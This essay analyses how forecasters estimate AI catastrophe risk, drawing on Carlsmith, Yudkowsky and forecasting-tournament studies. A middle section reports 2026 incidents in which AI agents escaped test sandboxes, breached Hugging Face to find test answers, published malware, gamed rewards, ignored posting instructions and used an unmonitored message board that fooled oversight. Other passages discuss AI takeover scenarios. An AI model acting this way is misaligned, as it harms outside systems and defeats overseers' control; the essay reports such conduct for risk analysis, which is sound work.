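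In its post, OpenAI warns against assuming "alignment by default" and calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post still favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

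OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a full cycle of deployment, failure, correction and redeployment. An internal model built to work alone for long periods got around its restrictions and posted results on a public website, although its user had told it to post them only on Slack. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures it had seen into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks. OpenAI said the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment."

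### How fast developers have to learn

Suppose that each serious AI failure has some chance of turning into a catastrophe, starting at 2%. If the chances for successive failures are p₁, p₂ and so on, the total risk after *n* failures is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If nobody learns anything, the chance stays at 2% and the total chance after 50 failures is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If each fix cuts the chance by a fifth, it falls from 2% to 1.6%, then 1.28%, and so on. These chances add up to 2%/0.2 = 10%, so the total stays near 10% however many failures follow. About half of it comes from the first three failures, before developers have learned much.

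| Between one failure and the next | Total risk after 50 failures |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 64% |
| A fix cuts the chance by a fifth | 10% |
| The same, but only every second failure leads to a fix | 18% |
| A fix cuts the chance by a fifth, and growing capability raises it by 10% | 15% |
| The same, but growing capability raises it by 25% | 64% |
| The same, but growing capability raises it by 30% | 96% |

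In the fifth row, the two effects cancel exactly, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If developers learn slightly faster than the danger grows, the total risk is limited, but catastrophe is nearly certain if they learn slightly more slowly and the failures continue.

Learning at this rate cannot produce a very low estimate by itself. The total chance of catastrophe is about five times the chance in the first failure, so an estimate below 1% requires a starting chance below 0.2%. If the starting chance is 0.2%, the total after 50 failures is about 1% if developers learn and 9.5% if they don't. A forecaster who is 90% confident that they will learn should estimate about 1.9%. The failure multiplier is then about 5, so even this forecaster's estimate depends heavily on developers learning from failures.

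### A failure with no second try

The model above assumes that every failure could be catastrophic, including the first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect the danger to come later and more suddenly. Yudkowsky called the decisive moment the "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin* (2022) and restated the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). He argues that developers can safely experiment only on AI too weak to kill everyone. Once AI is strong enough to do so, they have to rely on what they learned from the weaker systems, and if those lessons are wrong, nobody will be left to correct them. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

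Some of Yudkowsky's examples come from spaceflight. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that leaking fuel vapor had built up over eleven months in zero gravity, a condition that tests on Earth could not fully reproduce. NASA had planned a way to correct the Viking 1 lander by radio, but in 1982 it sent a software update for the battery that accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, and the lander could receive no further corrections. An AI developer's monitors and shutdown procedures could fail in a similar way, and the developer could not then use them to correct the failure.

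Several researchers have replied that developers will learn a great deal before any such moment. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay quote Paul Christiano, who expects trial and error to provide much of the needed feedback, and Sam Marks, who thinks AI systems may try to deceive people before they can do it well. Yudkowsky does not deny that developers can learn from early failures, but he doubts that they will learn enough.

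Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) separates these questions. He defines a critical try by the point at which AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could disempower humanity if it tried. From then on, people's safety depends on what the AI chooses to do. He divides such situations into four types:

- One AI system could take over alone. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system.
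- Several systems could take over by coordinating. This is harder to prevent, because people will probably use AI systems to police one another, but cutting off unmonitored communication between them might help.
- Several systems could disempower people by seeking power separately within a short period. Cutting off communication would not prevent this, since a war or one system's revolt could prompt the others to act.
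- Several systems could do so over a long period. People would then have more time to notice and stop each one.

Carlsmith also points out that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as they did with the Moon landing, after practicing in safer settings that are similar enough to the real one. The crux is whether AI developers can practice this way, and he thinks the strongest reason for doubt is that AI systems may actively work to defeat the tests. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* makes the optimistic case that developers can catch and fix misalignment even if they can't solve alignment.

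A second calculation shows how much the risk depends on how well fixes carry over to more capable systems. Suppose the first AI able to take over would have a 50% chance of doing so if developers had learned nothing from weaker systems, but they have fixed 50 failures in those systems. If each fix cuts the remaining risk by 5%, the risk falls to about 4%. If each cuts it by only 1%, the risk is still about 30%. The fixes might work equally well on the weaker systems in both cases, so developers could not tell from that success which case they were in.

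A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay adds that surviving the first critical try would not end the danger, because later systems would bring more. If the tries are independent and continue forever, catastrophe is eventually certain unless the risk in the *n*th try shrinks faster than 1/*n*. This condition matters less over a realistic number of tries. A risk of 2%/*n* in each try gives a cumulative risk of about 9% after 50 tries and 25% after a million.

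### The agent failures of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the tests. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

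Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to its assessment of them. An outside company had built the tests and mistakenly left internet access open, while Claude was told in its instructions that it had none. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Meta also said its models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

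These failures happened during internal tests or tests by outside partners, before or apart from any public release. Releasing the models in steps could not have limited the failures, because the models were already able to do harm while the companies were still testing them.

### Late detection

| Failure | Date in 2026 | When the company recognized it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Anthropic incident, with an early version of Opus 4.6 | January | August | About 7 months |
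| Earliest of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July | April | Late July | About 3 months |
| OpenAI agent's access to a Medicare portal | June 18 | August | At least 6 weeks |
| OpenAI agents' takeover of an internal server | June 26 | July 5 | 9 days |
| OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days |

The Medicare incident became public on September 10, twelve weeks after it happened.

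OpenAI had earlier warnings of the behavior that led to the Hugging Face breach. On May 12, an agent that was missing a file left a note for other agents on a shared internal server, and the notes grew into a message board. By May 26, agents had used the server to reach the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team saw some of this activity. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the message board, but they advised that the test could continue. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what the board meant. OpenAI had noticed the problem twice without starting the rest of the loop. The board was also the kind of unmonitored channel that Carlsmith worried about.

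Anthropic began looking for its incidents on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, said nothing in the company's answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January incident. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million and found no further cases as serious as the four incidents. The episode shows that one company can learn from another's failure if the other company discloses it.

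Safeguards against misuse can also fail for months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons had a gap from May 2025 to April 2026.

### Finding the causes

OpenAI traced much of the behavior to impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22%) were ones that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The company had trained the research model to be persistent, and the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to look for a way around the rules. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for getting around broken tools, and this behavior became more common during one of the training runs.

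Outside reviewers have checked only part of that account. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That request did not cover the warnings in May and June.

Anthropic revised its first diagnosis within weeks. On July 30, it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. Further tests showed that making the environment look more real hardly changed Mythos 5's behavior until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing the task, and that they were reckless about causing harm. It says it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It has found no single root cause.

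Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that supports one suspected cause. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could complete by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It had misbehaved less before this training. Flawed training tasks can therefore produce such behavior, although Anthropic does not think they explain all of it.

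### Why the damage stayed small

Everyone survived these failures, mostly because the agents weren't trying to do harm. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass tests, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Some defenses also worked, as Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and replaced two stolen credentials before OpenAI contacted it. But the agents had broken out of OpenAI's containment days earlier, so the outcome is weak evidence that people could survive a similar escape by agents intent on doing harm.

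### Pauses and repeated failures

Both companies gave up time and research to deal with the problem. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25. If its staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert about a model's behavior is a false alarm, they are now expected to pause the activity. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests and, more briefly, its internal ones. It also paused higher-risk training tasks for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August.

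Anthropic had acted before the incidents too. In February, it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing the model game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as faulty. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. That effort largely did not cover the tests run by outside companies, where Anthropic's incidents occurred.

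OpenAI's first repair failed less than two days after the repaired server came online. The company had rebuilt the compromised server and blocked the known weaknesses on July 5 and 6, and the tests resumed on July 7. Early on July 8, agents reached the internet through a different flaw. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier message board was in use, and the new agents soon built another. When a failure goes unnoticed during training, the model may learn from it before the developer knows it happened.

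OpenAI also had a better fix but had not applied it widely enough. When the Hugging Face breach began, OpenAI had already restored access to its long-running internal model under the new monitoring, but it had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding, not on research tests like these. It linked its agents to the breach on July 20, the day it published its account of that success. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke in.

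The best evidence that fixes carry over comes from Anthropic's simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This reduction of more than 60% is much larger than the one-fifth reduction in the model. If the chance of catastrophe fell by the same proportion, growing capability would have to multiply the danger by about 2.7 between failures to cancel the gain.

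The simulation probably overstates the progress because it repeats a failure Anthropic already knew about, and because the newer models acted only after stating that their environment was simulated. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the original incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real. At OpenAI, the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra was still exceeding its authorized tasks.

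Slow detection also makes effective fixes less useful. Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August. In between, it released Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Opus 5, and it could not have applied the lesson to any of them. At the current pace, AI time horizons double almost twice in seven months.

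## One assumption or many independent reasons

A skeptic can still give a low estimate while granting that governments often act late, that good behavior in current models is limited evidence, and that companies notice failures slowly. The skeptic's best reply is that the estimate rests on many modest reasons rather than on any one safeguard, so losing one of them changes the estimate only a little.

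Suppose a forecaster would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 32% if she had no reason for reassurance. She then finds five reasons that each halve her estimate, which brings it down to 1%. If one reason turns out to be worthless, her estimate rises only to 2%. Person A's estimate would rise almost seventeenfold if A's single defeater failed.

The reply works only if the reasons are independent. If one development would undermine several of them at once, the forecaster is relying on that development not happening, even if she never listed it as an assumption.

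### The case for many weak arguments

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended a similar style of reasoning in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person builds one model of a question, makes a best guess about each part and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the question from several perspectives and combines their conclusions, giving little weight to very uncertain perspectives.

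When an estimate multiplies a sequence of probabilities, one wrong number can make the result badly wrong. Karnofsky's example is Robin Hanson's argument for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Hanson listed ten propositions and gave each a probability of 50–80%, which puts the product between 0.1% and 11%. If the right probability for one of them were 1 in 100,000, Hanson's product would be tens of thousands of times too high. Carlsmith's six premises have the same form, so a cluster thinker might give them less weight than the record of earlier technologies.

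But Karnofsky recommended cluster thinking as a way to make better decisions, which he distinguished from reaching correct beliefs. He also warned that it does not automatically turn speculative probabilities into very low ones. A cluster thinker who distrusts an argument for a 30% risk has a reason to set the 30% aside, but still needs some other basis for saying 1%.

Karnofsky acknowledged that his idea overlapped with one from Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell employee, who contrasted many weak arguments with one relatively strong one. The advantage of having many arguments depends on how independent they are. If five independent arguments each have a 50% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are wrong is about 3%. If all five rely on the same fact, that chance could be as high as 50%.

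Some common reasons for doubting AI risk share an assumption. A skeptic might cite the record of earlier technologies, the failure of past predictions about AI, and the rule that strange conclusions need unusually good evidence, which Karnofsky calls "regression to normality." All three would lose much of their force if AI turned out to be very different from earlier technologies.

### Yudkowsky's objection to multiplying stages

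The forecaster with five reasons also builds a chain, since she multiplies by one half five times. Yudkowsky objects to such calculations, and *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, an Alignment Forum entry, illustrates the problem with an election. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each one. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

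By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of Silver's six stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures for the last two stages implied at most 25%. His low initial estimate may have been reasonable, but a candidate with enough support to pass four stages was likely to do well in the last two as well.

According to Yudkowsky, people's reluctance to give extreme probabilities makes the problem worse, because "you can drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero" by adding stages. The forecaster could replace "institutions will adapt" with separate reasons about legislators, regulators and courts. If she halved the risk for each, her estimate would fall by another factor of four, although she had learned nothing new.

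Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the right answer if each probability takes into account that all the earlier stages have happened, so Yudkowsky goes too far in advising against the method altogether. The forecaster has to estimate how much alignment research would help in a world where institutions have already failed to adapt and developers have failed to learn from accidents. Whatever caused those failures, such as a race between companies, may have weakened the research as well.

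### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, apply this kind of calculation to AI. They start from two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. They then sort the ways humanity could survive by which premise fails:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough.
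- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

The first premise is false in the first two stories, and the second premise is false in the others. Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, any one of which would be enough. They consider a period of a few thousand years and define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Their percentages are therefore not directly comparable with the XPT's.

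The estimated risk is the product of four probabilities, each the chance that a layer fails if all the earlier layers have failed. Someone who gives each layer a 50% chance of working gets a risk of 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each layer a 10% chance gets 66%, and a strong optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.01%. The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the optimist's, although their probabilities of failure for each layer differ only ninefold.

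The strong optimist's 0.01% depends on each later layer still having a 90% chance of working after the earlier ones have failed. Suppose the technical plateau fails because AI advances very quickly, and this speed lowers each remaining layer's chance of working to 50%. The risk is then 0.1 × 0.5³, or 1.25%, which is 125 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues note some overlap between the threats to alignment and to oversight, since AI systems in conflict with people would also be harder to control.

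They consider the strong optimist's position unreasonable. Even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity needs at least 75% confidence in alignment or oversight to keep the risk below 5%.

Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replies that Cappelen and colleagues have not shown that 90% confidence in alignment is unreasonable. Svarc argues that many goals may give an AI system some reason to seek power, but this doesn't imply that it would seek power whatever the consequences. A father needs some money and influence to care for his children, but more power is not always better for him. Svarc adds that nation-states also have conflicting goals, and conflict between them need not destroy humanity. In their response to critics, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could deter AI systems far more powerful than themselves, and say that over thousands of years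 nation-states pose a serious risk of extinction too.

If Svarc is right, a low estimate may be justified, but it would depend more on one reason. With 90% confidence in alignment and 50% in each of the other three layers, the risk is 1.25%. If alignment provides no protection, the risk rises tenfold, to 12.5%.

Reasons for optimism can also work against each other. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one of the more likely routes to a ban on dangerous research. In their example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody restricts further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets around the technology and destroys humanity. A forecaster who expects developers to prevent serious accidents should therefore be careful about also expecting a serious accident to prompt new laws.

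### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Return to the forecaster with five reasons and an estimate of 1%. Suppose there is a 20% chance of rapid AI progress, which would disable four of the five. In that case only one halving remains, and the risk is 16%. Her overall estimate should be

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 16% = 4%

Four fifths of this risk comes from the scenario she considers unlikely. Each increase of ten percentage points in the probability of rapid progress would add 1.5 points to the estimate.

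Some of the increase from 1% to 4% comes from admitting that the reasons might fail. If each of the four reasons had an independent 20% chance of failing, each would multiply the risk by 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 on average. The estimate would then be 32% × 0.6⁴ × 0.5, or about 2.1%. The rest of the increase, from 2.1% to 4%, comes from the four reasons failing together.

Rapid progress might weaken the reasons without disabling them. If each of the four still cut the risk by a quarter, the risk under rapid progress would be 32% × 0.75⁴ × 0.5, or about 5.1%, and the overall estimate would be 1.8%. This milder version is closer to the LEAP experts' forecasts, in which the risk for 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. In the example where rapid progress disables the four reasons, the risk is 16 times as high.

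### Which reasons need time

The five reasons in the example could stand for five that skeptics actually give.

| Reason | Does it need time? | Effect of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion | It provides time for the others | May continue in most of the economy, but does not delay AI companies' own use of new models |
| Institutional adaptation | Yes | Laws and regulators fall further behind |
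| Learning from failures | Yes | Stronger systems arrive before developers have found and fixed earlier faults |
| Time for alignment research | Yes | Researchers have fewer years, unless AI speeds up their work too |
| Physical difficulty of killing everyone | Mostly not | Remains, unless AI develops new weapons |

Slow diffusion is the hardest reason to classify. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to stay slow however quickly AI methods improve. If they are right and slow diffusion remains fully protective, rapid progress removes only three of the reasons. The risk under rapid progress is then 8%, and the overall estimate is 2.4%.

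However, much of the protection from slow diffusion comes from the time it gives institutions and researchers. A forecaster who halves the risk because diffusion is slow, and halves it again because institutions will have time to adapt, may be counting the same benefit twice. If two of her five reasons are the same, her estimate should be 2% even if there is no chance of rapid progress.

The physical difficulty of killing everyone does not depend on how quickly laws or safety research advance. But it offers less protection against a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity. If it cuts that risk by only a fifth, and the other reasons have the same effect as before, the estimate is 1.6% without rapid progress and 25.6% with it, or 6.4% overall.

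### The reasons XPT teams gave

The XPT provides evidence that skeptics have several different reasons. Each team summarized its members' arguments, and Hadshar condenses those for low AI risk into 13. The table sorts these 13 by the effect that rapid progress would have on them.

| Effect of rapid progress | Arguments for low risk |
|---|---|
| Contradicts them | AI needs new breakthroughs; attacks on AI systems may hold back their development; past forecasts of advanced AI have a poor record |
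| Leaves less time for them to work | AI safety research is growing; governments will regulate AI; people will defend themselves; AI may improve security as well as weaken it |
| Could strengthen or weaken them | AI systems may help with safety |
| Leaves them mostly intact | Killing everyone is very difficult; remote populations would survive; AI will not have ill intent; AI might seek resources in space; people will not give AI control over critical systems |

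Seven of the 13 arguments depend on AI progress being slow enough, and five mostly do not. Rapid progress would still leave several distinct arguments, so the skeptic's reply is partly right.

In one of those arguments, a team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples number about ten thousand, twice the threshold for extinction. Another team thought an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote tribes than to exterminate raccoons. The first team also argued that nuclear warfare has built-in delays, so letting AI make faster decisions would add danger without any benefit. Members of a different team pointed out that armed forces already want faster decisions when they suspect a nuclear attack.

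Some participants recognized that the arguments that depend on having time to respond are weaker if AI progresses rapidly. One team wrote that vaccines and antidotes take time to produce at scale, and that defenses against drones lag several years behind the drones. The optimists on another team expected regulation to develop if and when AI became a risk, which assumes that governments will have time to respond. Participants with higher estimates argued that a sudden advance might leave companies unprepared and allow only a few attempts at making AI safe. One team cited a 2022 contest whose forecasters underestimated AI progress on most tests but overestimated it on the one test related to safety.

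A team's summary does not show how many of its arguments each member accepted. A member who estimated 0.1% might have relied on a single argument that a teammate found unconvincing. The 13 arguments also do not provide 13 separate reductions in risk, since the difficulty of killing everyone and the survival of remote populations are closely related.

The superforecasters' conditional forecasts give some idea of how much the surviving arguments matter to their estimates. In LEAP, their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 roughly doubled, from 2.4% to about 5%, when they assumed rapid progress. If they had relied on five equal reasons and rapid progress had invalidated four, it would have quadrupled. Either they rely heavily on reasons that don't depend on having time, or they expect the reasons that do to hold even when AI advances quickly.

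### The removal test

A reader can check any optimistic view for hidden dependence in four steps:

1. List the premises that lower the estimate, and estimate the risk without any of them.
2. Remove each premise in turn, by assuming that it is false, and estimate the risk again.
3. Look for a development that would undermine several premises together, and remove all of those at once.
4. Estimate the probability of that development and include it in the overall estimate.

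The fourth step raises the estimate from 1% to 4% for the forecaster with five reasons. The table compares the result of each removal with the corrected 4%.

| Reasons removed | New estimate | Failure multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| One that needs time | 4.8% | 1.2 |
| Two that need time | 6.4% | 1.6 |
| Physical difficulty | 8% | 2 |
| All four that need time | 16% | 4 |
| All five | 32% | 8 |

In the first row, the calculation is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 16% = 4.8%. Removing one time-dependent reason barely changes the total because most of the risk comes from the case of rapid progress, where that reason already fails. Someone who tested only one reason at a time would conclude that physical difficulty matters most and that the others hardly matter. The reactor safety committee warned of the same mistake.

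The test gives a different result for the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises. Because his premises describe how a catastrophe would happen, removing a reason for optimism means raising the probability of a premise to 100%. Doing this to the fifth premise removes their confidence that people would contain the damage, and it multiplies their 0.2% risk estimate by 20. Doing it to any other premise multiplies the estimate by at most 4. Their low estimate therefore depended much more on this one reason than on any other.

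The fourth premise, that some systems seek power and do very large damage, probably shares a cause with the fifth. If people cannot detect or stop power-seeking systems early, they may be unable to stop them later. Raising both premises to 100% gives a risk of about 17%, 80 times the original. A 10% chance that people fail this completely to detect and stop such systems would raise the overall estimate from 0.2% to about 1.9%.

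Rapid progress could cause such a failure, but so could a race between states, which could weaken institutions, safety research and learning from accidents even if AI advanced slowly. AI systems that deceive their developers could hide the failures that developers need to learn from and also mislead alignment researchers. A reader who removes only the premises that need time would miss these shared causes, and so has to repeat the third step for each one.

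## Searching for the question that divides the two camps

The removal test measures how much one person's estimate depends on a premise. Two people who disagree could each take the test and still not know what evidence would bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute ran two studies to look for such evidence, mostly in the form of questions that will be answered by 2030. Its researchers scored each question by how much the answer should change one person's estimate and how much it should narrow the gap between two people's estimates.

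### Value of information

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) defines the value of information as how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their belief. In one of its examples, a person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some event at 20%. Their risk estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The average of these two figures, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must equal the current estimate: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

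The simplest measure of the question's value is the average size of the change. The person has a 20% chance of moving down by 18.8 points and an 80% chance of moving up by 4.7 points, an average of 7.5 points. If the reassuring event plays the part of the defeater in the formula for the overall estimate *P*, then

average change = 2·s·(1 − s)·(b − a)

The institute used logarithms instead, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. On this scale, the change from an old estimate *p* to a new estimate *q* is

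d(q, p) = q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

and the value of information is

s·d(a, P) + (1 − s)·d(b, P)

The researchers compared each score with that of a perfect question, which would reveal whether AI will cause the catastrophe. The example reaches about 5% of that maximum, and few questions did better. Counting only each participant's best question, the median score was 5.3% of the maximum for people concerned about AI risk and 9.5% for skeptics.

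### Value of discrimination

The value of discrimination measures how far the answer should narrow the gap between two people. If *G* is the gap now, *G*₁ the gap if the event happens, *G*₀ the gap if it doesn't, and *c* a probability that combines the two people's forecasts of the event, then

value of discrimination = G − [c·G₁ + (1 − c)·G₀]

A positive value means that the two people should end up closer together, and a negative value means further apart. The institute again measured the gaps with logarithms. For *c*, it took the geometric mean of the two people's odds.

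Suppose Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Whether the growth will happen is an ideal question for them, because they would know the answer by 2030 and it would remove almost all of their disagreement. Neither study found a question that came close to this for its typical participants.

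### Eight weeks of argument

The first study is the one Ezra Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

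For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each of them also had a call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Together with the researchers, the participants produced about 250 ideas for questions and made quick forecasts on the 33 most promising.

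They were estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this more narrowly than Ord does, as extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate may have caused little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

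By the end of this study, each group could summarize the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did, so a lack of time to absorb the arguments for AI risk is a poor explanation for their disagreement. Some readers of the XPT results, including Scott Alexander, had suspected that problem among its superforecasters. The difficulty of killing every last person explains only part of the gap, since the two groups' medians were still 1% and 32% for an AI disaster that kills more than 60% of humanity within five years.

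### The best shared question

The most promising question was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. The researchers examined all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. This question, which they asked in two slightly different versions, narrowed the gap most for 49 pairs. No other question did so for more than seven.

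Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the pair whose score was the median. They call the skeptic Blake and the concerned participant Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

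The combined probability of the finding is 22%, and the researchers expect the gap to shrink from 22.7 points to 21.5. They get 21.5 by applying the percentage reduction from their logarithmic measure to the original gap. Averaging the two gaps directly gives 21.7. Either way, the best question in the study would leave about 95% of the disagreement unresolved.

Nearly all the change would be in Yael's estimate, and the gap between Yael and Blake would narrow only if METR found nothing. Yael does not expect it to narrow on average, because people cannot consistently expect evidence to lower their own estimate. With Yael's 31.5% chance of the finding, the average gap afterwards is still 22.7 points. With Blake's 15%, it is 20.9 points, so the expected narrowing comes from Blake's greater confidence that Yael will turn out to have worried too much.

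### A load-bearing premise is not always a crux

A load-bearing premise is part of one person's estimate, whereas a crux is a question whose answer would bring two people's estimates closer together. The study's medians show how easily there can be one without the other. Before any of these events, the skeptics' median was 0.10% and the concerned group's was 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens |
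|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the three abilities | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| Researchers find a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |

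The median skeptic is 99% confident that METR will not find the three abilities, and would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, if it did. By any reasonable threshold, the low estimate depends heavily on this assumption. But if the assumption failed, the concerned group would be at 25%, still 24 points above the skeptics.

Such premises also tend to have a low value of information. The average change in an estimate is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), which shrinks towards zero as confidence approaches 100%. If person A were 99.9% confident in the defeater instead of 95%, A's failure multiplier would rise from 16.8 to 91, but the average change would fall from 0.94 points to 0.02. A search for questions with a high value of information will therefore miss the premises that people hold most firmly.

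A theoretical solution to alignment would remove most of the disagreement, because the concerned group's estimate would fall from 25% to 2% while the median skeptic's would not change. But both groups think such a solution is only 5% likely. Without one, the concerned group would become slightly more worried, so learning the answer would widen the gap by about 2% on average.

Both groups paid most attention to their own peers. Among questions due by 2030, the most informative for the skeptics was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put extinction risk at 5% or more, and the most informative for the concerned group was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The question about alignment researchers was also expected to widen the gap between the groups by about 10%, more than any other in the study, because most skeptics gave those researchers' opinions no weight.

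### Disagreements beyond 2030

Since the questions for 2030 explained so little, the researchers looked at what the participants expected later. They identified four main disagreements:

- how long AI will take to become far more capable than people in every relevant domain;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI;
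- how well society will respond to the danger.

The first disagreement is about how quickly AI would gain power after it matches people at most mental work, which both groups expected by 2100. Skeptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and that AI would need much better robots to gain power over physical resources. The concerned group replied that an AI could pay, persuade or blackmail people to act for it, and expected human-level AI to speed up further research. The median date given for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

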